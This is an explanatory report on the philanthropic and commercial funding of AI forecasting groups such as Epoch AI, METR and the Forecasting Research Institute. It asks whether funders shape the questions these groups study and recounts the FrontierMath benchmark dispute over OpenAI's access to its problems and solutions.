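The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* puts the total at more than $5 billion and notes that Good Ventures has no staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*, Open Philanthropy worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history, so a grant credited to any of the three names usually comes from the same fortune. Coefficient Giving now also raises money from other donors, over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, but its first two big pooled funds were for lead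 poisoning and economic growth, not AI.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers, estimates that Coefficient gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025, more than twice the combined total of the other funders on its list. The figures are rough, and forecasting gets only a small part of the money.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Most of its grants aim to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity, and Tallinn's priorities include liability laws and off-switches for AI. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains how it divides the money. Twelve recommenders estimated how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do. Tallinn estimated, in the same form, how much he wanted to defer to each recommender. Software then simulated many ways of dividing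 the money, and Tallinn could adjust the result.

A dozen people recommended grants totaling $34.33 million in the round, but all the money was Tallinn's. The recommenders often disagreed. Those in one track recommended $1.53 million for the AI Futures Project, those in a second $361,000, and those in a third nothing. RAND's center for technology and security policy received about $1 million, and the Millennium Project, an older network of futurists, received $15,950.

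Several other funders matter to particular groups. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED, gave METR its first large-scale money. Schmidt Sciences, funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, mostly supports academic research. Longview Philanthropy advises rich donors and directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing for AI safety in 2025, but the bulletin projects that it will give about $250 million in 2026. Its AI safety interests are biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effect on young people. Neither Epoch AI's *Funders* nor METR's published donor list includes the foundation.

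### Who gets what

| Group | Main work | Largest known funders | Paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Trends in AI computing power, cost and capability | Coefficient Giving, $47.8 million (June 2022–October 2026); Tallinn and his fund, $1.2 million (2025–26) | AI companies, investors and governments |
| METR | Tests of AI agents and of safeguards at AI companies | Various donors, about $71 million in commitments (announced August 2026) | A small contract with the European AI Office |
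| AI Futures Project | Scenarios and forecasts of advanced AI | Private donors, $3.05 million; Survival and Flourishing Fund, $2.04 million (both 2025) | Not established |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panels and research on forecasting methods | Coefficient Giving, $17.6 million (since December 2022) | Not established |
| Metaculus | A public forecasting website | Coefficient Giving, $11.25 million (May 2022–April 2024); Survival and Flourishing Fund, $750,000 (2025) | Forecasts and tournaments for organizations |
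| Sage | Explainers about AI and forecasting software | Coefficient Giving, $1.1 million; Survival and Flourishing Fund, $170,000 (2025) | Not established |

The amounts are awards, some of which take years to pay out, and some of Tallinn's are pledges to match other people's gifts. The 2025 grant to the AI Futures Project, best known for its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, is easy to count twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $2,035,000, including $95,000 already awarded as an advance and a $500,000 matching pledge. The remaining $1.44 million is the sum that the AI Futures Project (2025) reported receiving in September, along with $3.05 million from private donors it did not name. Tallinn's share of this money was therefore at most about 40 percent. The AI Futures Project now describes its main funders as Tallinn's fund and "a major individual donor". Because that donor is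 unnamed, readers cannot judge whether the donor has a stake in the forecasts.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research showed that selecting and training forecasters improves accuracy, is chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* records $6.3 million for the institute over three years from December 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records a further $10.08 million over three years from February 2025. Earmarked grants were much smaller. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records $1,071,000 for a panel of AI experts, and another $100,000 went to testing how well language models forecast.

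Metaculus received $5.5 million in May 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development*, then $3 million in 2023 and $2.75 million in 2024. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* mentions that Metaculus also sells forecasting services, including tournaments on subjects a client chooses. Metaculus's total income is not known, so the share that came from these grants cannot be calculated.

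### Epoch's 96 percent

Epoch publicly lists each gift of $70,000 or more it has received since June 2022, with the donor's name and nearly always the amount.

| Donor | Itemized gifts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,246,000 | 2.5% |
| Five other donors | $965,000 | 1.9% |
| Total | $50,056,707 | 100% |

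Epoch lists Tallinn and his fund separately, but they are one source of money. Two fortunes therefore account for 98 percent of the total. The concentration has also grown a little. Coefficient's share was about 93 percent before October 2026, when it gave $22.7 million, nearly half of everything it has ever given Epoch.

The calculation leaves out gifts below $70,000, a grant from Schmidt Sciences whose size Epoch does not give, and all paid work. Each of these would lower Coefficient's share of Epoch's income. For the share to fall below 80 percent, they would have to add up to more than $9.7 million:

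$47,845,707 ÷ 0.80 − $50,056,707 ≈ $9,750,000

By the estimate quoted earlier, about a fifth of think tanks are above that mark. Epoch probably is too, unless its consulting business is much larger than its donor list suggests. The totals cover more than four years, so the share in any single year could be quite different.

Coefficient has earmarked only about 7 percent of the money it has given Epoch: $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centers, $600,000 for computing and $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. The rest was general support. Epoch can therefore choose most of its own work, but it could not easily survive losing its main donor. Its other listed donors have given $2.2 million in all, less than a tenth of Coefficient's latest grant.

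### METR's longer list

METR names 17 donors or groups of donors and adds that there are many others. Those named include long-established American foundations such as Pew and Packard, people from the trading firm Jane Street, Schmidt Sciences, Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving is not among those named. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses free access to their models. METR's *Why donate?* says a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations independent and trustworthy.

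METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than all the gifts Epoch has itemized since 2022 combined. METR plans to spend the money on work that includes measuring what AI agents can do on their own, tracking whether AI is speeding up its own development, and investigating incidents.

METR's long list of donors is weaker evidence of independence than it may seem, because it doesn't give amounts. Seventeen donors might each give about 6 percent, or one might give 90 percent. The only figure available for an individual source suggests that some give relatively little. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $548,000 for METR in 2025, less than one percent of what METR raised in those six months of 2026, and $428,000 of that was conditional on METR finding matching donations.

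Some of METR's funders also distribute other people's money. Longview passes on gifts from the donors it advises, and Coefficient helped pay Longview's early running costs. Counting organizations therefore overstates how many people independently decided to fund METR, though Coefficient's support doesn't mean that Longview's donors act on behalf of Moskovitz and Tuna. METR's position still looks safer than Epoch's. If Pew stopped giving, METR would still have Packard, whereas every other donor on Epoch's list has given less than three percent of what Coefficient has.

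### The paying clients

Epoch lists 13 organizations under "collaborations and consultations". Four of them develop leading AI models, and they account for eight of the 17 projects.

| Type of organization | Names | Work since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic | Building and checking the FrontierMath benchmark, evaluating models, a joint report, a small benchmark pilot |
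| Investors | Bridgewater's AIA Labs, Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Consultations, research on a method of training AI |
| Public bodies | EU AI Office, Britain's technology department and its Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Technical advice, data on generations of AI chips |
| Others | The electric power research body EPRI, the AI Index, METR, the software company Blitzy | Reports on electricity demand and development costs, software tests |

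Epoch does not disclose the fees it charges and may not list projects worth less than $30,000. It says most of its funding comes from grants and donations. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, because otherwise its donors would be subsidizing companies such as Google. Any profit goes mainly into its public research.

Before accepting a partner, Epoch asks itself whether it can publish the work and whether it will have full editorial control over what it publishes. It makes some exceptions on publication, such as when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. An outsider would need to see the contracts to know how often the answer to each question was yes.

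Epoch's clients ask about subjects close to their own business, as Monsanto did at the Institute for the Future. EPRI wanted to know how much electricity AI would need, and an investment firm wanted to know how far a training method could scale. Epoch would plausibly have studied both questions anyway, and the fees may only have led it to do so sooner.

Commercial research firms, such as SemiAnalysis, which follows the chip industry, sell subscriptions instead. As with Hudson's multi-client study, a firm with many subscribers depends far less on any one payer than Epoch does. But nobody will subscribe to figures that are free, so the firm has to withhold some of its best data from non-subscribers. People who can't afford the subscription can't check the numbers, and AI companies and their investors are among the customers most able to pay.

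### Why so few donors?

Coefficient's own explanation is that the benefits of science and technology research spread widely and are hard to charge for. If Epoch estimates how much computing power AI companies will use in 2030, a power company deciding whether to build a plant and a minister drafting a law can both use the estimate without paying for it, so each has a reason to let someone else pay. Governments have the same incentive, since most of the benefit of a free forecast goes to people in other countries.

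That explains why the market supplies too little public forecasting, but not why so few foundations stepped in. The same argument applies to cancer research, which has many funders. Timing probably matters more. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when most donors had no reason to think the subject urgent. The people who would pay for AI forecasts then were mainly those who already expected AI to change the world and worried about how, which makes funder selection likely.

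Coefficient also wanted to use the forecasts. Its staff often predict how their grants will turn out, and Open Philanthropy had been funding forecasting projects since 2015. It gave Metaculus $5.5 million expecting better planning tools for itself, its grantees and others. It was partly a customer, but everyone else could read what it had paid for. It later set up a separate forecasting fund and closed it in March 2026, but Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants from other funds, including its main AI fund. Epoch's largest grant came seven months after the closure, so Coefficient was still interested in trend measurement.

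New donors often rely on the judgment of the old ones. Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, said in its $3.9 million appeal, *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), that Longview and Coefficient had endorsed it and were recommending it to donors they knew. Such endorsements save a new donor months of checking, but they also mean that a forecaster whom Coefficient's staff consider weak may have trouble raising money from people who have never met them. Some of the new funds also get money from the old donors. Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026, got its initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others.

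Tallinn's fund is trying to bring in more donors, partly by pledging to match each dollar a group raises elsewhere with between 50 cents and three dollars. At a one-for-one match, METR would have to raise $428,000 from other donors to collect its full pledge. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a fund that will support forecasting among other work. The new fund is based on the expectation that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that the field has too few organizations to use it. If that is right, forecasters may soon be able to choose among donors, which hardly any of them could do before.

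### What a grant can pay for

Trend measurement suits general support because its value depends on repetition. A client may pay for one estimate of the cost of training a model, but it has little reason to pay for yearly updates so that others can see the trend. Somebody also has to maintain the data between reports, but a contract normally ends when the client has its answer.

General support also lets a group change its plans. The AI Futures Project told donors in 2025 that it would spend three months trying different activities and then pursue the most promising. It gave a 50 to 75 percent chance that role-playing exercises for officials would be a priority and a 25 to 50 percent chance that it would improve its main forecasts. It said donors were betting on the team rather than on specific activities. Donors who agree to this in advance have less reason to complain about a change than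 the civil defense officials who hired Hudson.

METR says independent funding lets it follow the most promising lines of research. In one of its studies, a randomized trial, experienced software developers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A company that sells such tools would have had little reason to commission that trial. Public research like this also has no customer who could keep it secret.

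The freedom a grant provides lasts only as long as the grant, so the renewal date matters as much as the amount. The Forecasting Research Institute received its second three-year award in February 2025, about ten months before the first was due to end, so it did not have to look for clients as the Institute for the Future had.

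## Do philanthropic funders decide which questions AI forecasters ask?

Coefficient Giving has written forecasts as well as paid for them. Between 2020 and 2023, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, its researchers estimated when AI would be able to do most human work and how quickly the change would come, because it wanted the answers for its grantmaking. Groups it funds have since taken up many of the same questions, and some of their answers have been awkward for a funder that spends heavily on work about the dangers of AI.

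### The funder's own forecasts

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of her work, points out that Open Philanthropy probably held most of the money in AI safety, so a mistake about dates could have sent a lot of money to the wrong projects.

Cotra forecast when developers could build "transformative" AI, meaning software that could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20 or 30 percent a year. She adapted the term from Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation. She estimated how much computing power developers would need to train a system comparable to a human brain and when they could afford it, and arrived at a median date of 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to spread her conclusions widely, partly because they did not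 yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view". Well over a hundred later posts and comments on two online forums link to the draft.

Her colleague Tom Davidson tried to answer a similar question without looking at how modern AI works. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should believe who knew only how much effort researchers had put in since 1956 and that they had not yet succeeded. If each year counts as a failed attempt, a rule devised by the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of success in the next year at 1 in *n* + 2 after *n* failures. After 64 failures that is 1 in 66, which works out to about 20 percent by the end of 2036. Davidson objected that the rule assumes a 50 percent chance of success in the very first year. If that chance was really 1 in 300, it has fallen to 1 in 364 after 64 failures, and the chance of success within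 the next sixteen years is

1 − (363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379) = 1 − 363/379 ≈ 4%

He got higher figures when he counted researchers' time or computing power instead of years, because both were growing fast. His central estimate was about 8 percent, but he thought anything from 1 to 18 percent was plausible and warned that others using his method would get different results.

In a later report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of it. His best guess was that training the second kind would take 10,000 times as much "effective compute", meaning computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If human investment alone raised effective compute about threefold a year, that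 increase would take eight years. He then built a fuller model in which AI does a growing share of the research on AI and computer chips. It gave about five years with his best guesses, and a median of about three once he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. Its median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's framework gave with the same assumptions about training.

### From the foundation to its grantees

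Epoch AI helped produce the 2023 report by programming the model and running the simulations, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch later built its own economic model, GATE, which borrowed Cotra's way of estimating how much computing power advanced AI would need, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute asked people in its 2022 tournament to forecast some of the inputs to Cotra's model. It later designed a whole survey around the idea that AI research done by AI could cause an explosion of capabilities, as its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains. That idea is central to Davidson's model.

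The people overlap too. Davidson thanked three founders of Epoch for their help or comments, along with Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who later worked on *AI 2027*. He also thanked Carl Shulman, who had introduced many of the core ideas, and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Both have since appeared on Epoch's list of donors. Cotra moved to METR in 2025, according to AI Prophecy Index's *Thinker Profile*. METR does not name Coefficient among its donors, so staff as well as grants can bring a question to a group. The field is also small. In *GATE review*, an assessment that Epoch published, Greenblatt described one possible audience for the paper as people like himself, "Tom, Daniel K., Eli" and others who knew the details.

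People were asking the question years before Open Philanthropy existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by 2010, and Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made similar predictions around 2000. Open Philanthropy paid salaries to people who wanted to spend a year or more on the question and later gave grants to groups already interested in it, so it selected forecasters by the question they asked rather than the answer they gave.

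### What the earmarks pay for

An earmarked grant shows which subject a funder wanted to fund. Epoch AI lists the following gifts for particular subjects since June 2022, leaving out one grant for computing.

| Subject | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public tracker of data centers | Coefficient Giving | $2,740,000 |
| Tests of AI capability | Coefficient Giving and Leopold Aschenbrenner | $270,000 |
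| AI models used in biology | Sentinel Bio | $165,000 |
| Robotics | Girish Sastry | $100,000 |
| Trial of a test based on open mathematics problems | Schmidt Sciences | Not disclosed |

The data center tracker accounts for 84 percent of the disclosed earmarked money, and no gift is earmarked for jobs, wages, schools or the environment. But earmarked gifts make up less than 7 percent of Epoch's itemized gifts, and Epoch has worked on some of those subjects anyway. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* mentions studies of what would happen if AI automated remote work, and polls on how people use AI. Epoch also worked on AI's energy use with an electricity research body rather than a donor.

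Small donors are more likely than Coefficient to name a subject. Outside the two main fortunes, nearly half of the money on Epoch's list is earmarked, compared with about 6 percent of Coefficient's, again leaving out the computing grant. Sentinel Bio is listed as a donor but comes close to being a client. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) gives the Sentinel Bio biology project as an example of paid work, for which Epoch delivered a brief private report and published the data. A donor with $80,000 can buy an answer to a particular question. Coefficient has less need to do so, because it can give general support to a group whose priorities it already likes.

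The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is a better place to look for neglected questions, because Open Philanthropy earmarked about $1.1 million for it and each survey covers a new theme. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents the panel as a way to map the full range of expert and public opinion. Three of the seven surveys from the fourth to the tenth were mainly about AI research, the date of human-level AI, and catastrophe. The other four covered security and geopolitics, the economy, robotics, and the benefits of AI (reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). The survey on the date of human-level AI also asked whether AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and about two thirds of the experts expected that it would.

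The panel's agenda is broader than its funder's main worries, though it still leans toward very large events. The survey on risk counted a harm as "major" if it caused at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Software that wrongly refused thousands of people a mortgage or a welfare payment would not meet that threshold. A welfare charity funding the same panel would probably have asked about such harms first.

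### The tournament

The strongest evidence that Open Philanthropy's funding did not determine its forecasters' answers comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) to forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Participants worked in teams, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. Some of the prize money went to those who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly guessed what others would predict. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds.

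| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI one, at 4 percent against 2.13 percent. The institute then tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics at 0.12 percent.

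The low estimate appears to go against Open Philanthropy's interest, since it weakens the case for the foundation's largest AI grants. The institute published the estimate in 2023, and the foundation still gave the institute a larger grant in 2025, which suggests that it did not punish the institute for an unwelcome result.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned that AI will probably kill everyone, disputes that the numbers were unwelcome to Open Philanthropy. He thinks the foundation itself expected advanced AI to be decades away and the risk to be modest. He notes that it once ran an essay contest inviting people to change its views, and says all the prizes went to arguments for later dates or lower risk. If he is right, the superforecasters only gave the foundation a more extreme version of what it already believed.

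A foundation looking for forecasters who shared its beliefs would have chosen people who expected much faster progress than the superforecasters did. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. Cotra had publicly predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025, as one of the replies in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* points out.

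The expert sample is better evidence of selection. About 42 percent of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has close ties to Open Philanthropy, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The higher estimates therefore came from a sample that drew heavily on the funder's circle, whose members did not need to be pressured into worrying.

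In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had been settled by then. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so than the experts. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with the experts' 24.6 percent. The superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about the long-term risks. The scores undermine the superforecasters' view of how fast AI would improve, but they don't show whether their estimate of 0.38 percent was too low.

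The superforecasters' forecasts have since changed a lot. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), their median date for human-level AI, if it comes this century, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. A month later, in the institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), they put the chance of a major AI-driven harm by 2050 at 70 percent, compared with the experts' 62 percent. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The superforecasters are now closer to what their main funder fears, but rapid progress in AI is enough to explain that.

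### Slower programmers

METR's best-known awkward result came from an experiment, not a forecast. In early 2025, it gave 16 experienced programmers who maintained open-source software 246 tasks on their own projects, choosing at random whether they could use AI tools on each. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers believed it was making them faster.

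The companies that sell such tools can't have liked this, but they don't fund METR, and METR cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies either. The interest of METR's donors is less clear. Someone who gives out of fear that AI will soon speed up its own development might find the result reassuring and give less. METR evidently doesn't expect that reaction, because its donations page features the trial as one of three examples of its work. The trial shows that METR will publish a result that makes AI look less capable, but its donors may well have been pleased to have funded such a surprising result.

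METR ran the trial to develop an early warning of AI speeding up AI research. It calls this a top priority, and Davidson had modeled such a speedup two years earlier, so the trial is not evidence of an independent agenda.

The result also became outdated quickly. METR had described it as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting. That summer it gave some of the same tasks to an AI agent working alone, whose code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a human review. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, the estimates suggested a speedup, but METR did not trust them because so many programmers were avoiding tasks they might have to do without AI. In May 2026 it estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, with an 80% success rate. Three weeks earlier, the best figure had been an hour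 and a half.

### Epoch and Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a founder and associate director of Epoch, left with three other employees to start Mechanize, a company that makes data for training AI to automate work. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that this came close to confirming that Epoch's research had been contributing directly to developing frontier AI. That possibility was uncomfortable for people who had supported Epoch to reduce the risks of AI.

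That June, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that his staff disagreed about whether advancing AI would be good for society and that Epoch was "decidedly neutral" on the question. It would work on projects that sped AI up or slowed it down, as long as their main purpose was to improve public understanding. He added that another founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left earlier to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety, and that Epoch regarded both departures as natural.

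Critics have a point that Epoch's work can favor one side even if Epoch is neutral. Sevilla acknowledged that many of Epoch's projects may help advance AI, and a company planning its next model can probably do more with a study of what limits AI's growth than a legislator can. But to give such a study to legislators and keep it from companies, Epoch would have to stop publishing openly, and open publication is the main reason to fund it as a charity.

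The main donors kept funding Epoch. Coefficient's $8.5 million grant is dated the same month as the launch of Mechanize, so it was probably decided earlier, but the roughly $25 million it gave in 2026 for the tracker and general support was decided after the launch. Jaan Tallinn, whose priorities include off-switches for AI, had given $600,000 in the January before the launch, and his fund gave another $646,000 in 2026. The donors may have accepted Sevilla's argument, or they may have been reassured that the four had left. Either way, Epoch had employed people whose hopes for AI were nearly the opposite of its funders' and had promoted one of them to its second tier of management. That is hard to explain if the funders were selecting for opinions about whether AI progress is good.

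### Shared beliefs

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) made the broader complaint that Open Philanthropy's mistaken views on AI timelines and risk "were in control of funding". He recalled its staff telling him that Cotra's report, and another by Joseph Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5 percent, represented the views that would decide MIRI's chances of a grant. Applicants who heard this would know which premises to address, without anyone asking them to change a conclusion. Yudkowsky was himself a disappointed applicant, which gives him a reason to remember the episode unkindly, but he also publicly asked for evidence against his account.

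One reply to Yudkowsky described a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, part of the same circle, in which eight people gave median dates for human-level AI ranging from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. Another said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money funded work aimed at earlier dates and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. Someone who had helped to program Davidson's model recalled that a working version existed by December 2021, before ChatGPT made early dates respectable. These are recollections by people close to the foundation, and nobody has checked them against a list of grants, but they make it unlikely that Cotra's median determined who got money.

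Her report also fared better than Yudkowsky suggests. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) finds that most of her disputed assumptions held up, but that her date was about twenty years too late. By 2022, two years after her original forecast, she had already moved the date a decade earlier, to 2040. A foundation that only wanted its beliefs confirmed would have had little use for a researcher who revised her published forecast that much.

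The groups that Coefficient supports also disagree widely, and their disagreements are easy to find. The worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up gave a probability more than 150 times as high as the skeptics did, and Epoch published Greenblatt's criticisms of its own model. This is good evidence that no funder is enforcing an answer. It is much weaker evidence on whether funders influence which questions get asked, because nearly all of these people are arguing about when AI will be able to do most human work and what will happen then. Besiroglu, who left to speed up the automation of that work, had helped Davidson with his report on how fast it would come.

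## What happened when OpenAI paid for a mathematics benchmark?

Epoch AI is funded mainly by general support, but OpenAI paid for its best-known product, the mathematics test FrontierMath, as contract research in 2024. Epoch introduced the benchmark publicly that November without naming the client, and six weeks later OpenAI announced a record score on it. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark or could read most of the answers.

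### A secret exam

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem would take a specialist hours or days. Each answer is a large number or some other exact mathematical object, so a program can check it and a model has less than a 1 percent chance of guessing it. Epoch gave six leading models plenty of time and let them run code, but none solved more than 2 percent of the problems.

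A model that has seen a solution in training can repeat it without being able to solve the problem. Epoch therefore published only a few sample problems, and the contributors signed agreements to keep their problems confidential.

### What OpenAI bought

The idea for the benchmark seems to have been Epoch AI's. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and Epoch approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published only in late January 2025, sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could read the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch would hold back for independent tests. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed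 OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly.

OpenAI later paid for an extra set of harder problems, called Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact division as of early 2026, excluding the published samples.

| Set | Problems | Problems OpenAI could read | Solutions OpenAI could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

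No other AI company had this access.

OpenAI also promised not to train its models on the material, but only verbally. Taken literally, the promise did not prohibit some other valuable uses. A company could test several unfinished versions of a model on the problems and continue with whichever did best, without training on the problems themselves. It could also hire people to write similar problems and train on those.

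### December and January

Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement but received it only shortly before December 20, when OpenAI presented its o3 model. OpenAI said o3 had solved 25.2 percent of the benchmark's problems. The same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support" in a footnote to the fifth version of its paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

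The footnote did not mention who owned the problems or who could read the solutions. Epoch explained OpenAI's access only in January, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, dates that disclosure to the same day as the footnote. The explanation came after someone complained on LessWrong that contributors still had not heard about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, who was still at Epoch, apologized. "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent," he wrote.

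Epoch's first explanation was confusing. Besiroglu wrote as though Epoch already had a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, then said that his team was still developing the set. Glazer believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test.

### Was the score wrong?

The Effective Altruism Forum user bruce collected statements from both sides, including OpenAI's account from its employee Nat McAleese. McAleese wrote that OpenAI had not used the benchmark to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. He said OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after fixing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce. If so, OpenAI went beyond its verbal promise by also not using the problems to choose between versions. Outsiders could not check his account,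 which covered only those two models.

Epoch tested o3 after OpenAI released it in April 2025, and the model scored about 10 percent, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI had disclosed that its own higher figure took a great deal of computing power on each answer. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said on the December livestream that o3 passed 25 percent "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (quoted in *Nobody's Perfect*).

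Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used more computing power per answer, or better software for running the model, or a different selection of problems (180, compared with Epoch's 290). The selection probably cannot explain all of it. A quarter of 180 is 45 problems. If those 45 were among the later 290, a model that solved them and nothing else would have scored

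45 ÷ 290 ≈ 15.5%

which is still well above 10 percent. OpenAI had probably tested a stronger version than the one it sold, or spent far more on running it.

The low score is mild evidence against cheating, because OpenAI had the solutions to about four fifths of the problems in Epoch's test. A model that had memorized them should have done much better. But this applies only to the o3 that OpenAI released, because Epoch never tested the December version.

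The problems that Epoch held back allow a more direct check on later models. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2026, solved 52 percent of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the others. In Tier 4 the difference went the other way, with 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of those it lacked. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The samples are small, however. The standard error of the first difference is

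√(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 237 + 0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 53) ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 percentage points. The result therefore fits anything from a disadvantage of about 5 points on the problems OpenAI had solutions for to an advantage of about 25. It rules out wholesale memorization but not a modest benefit.

Many of FrontierMath's problems also contained errors, a worse flaw that was unrelated to OpenAI's access. In 2024 Epoch rechecked a random sample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* later assumed an error rate of 10 percent to be on the safe side. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records 135 corrections and 12 removals. A mistake in an answer key usually makes a right answer count as wrong, so the early scores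 were, if anything, too low. Secrecy kept the solutions from most AI companies, but it also prevented other mathematicians from checking the problems and perhaps finding the mistakes.

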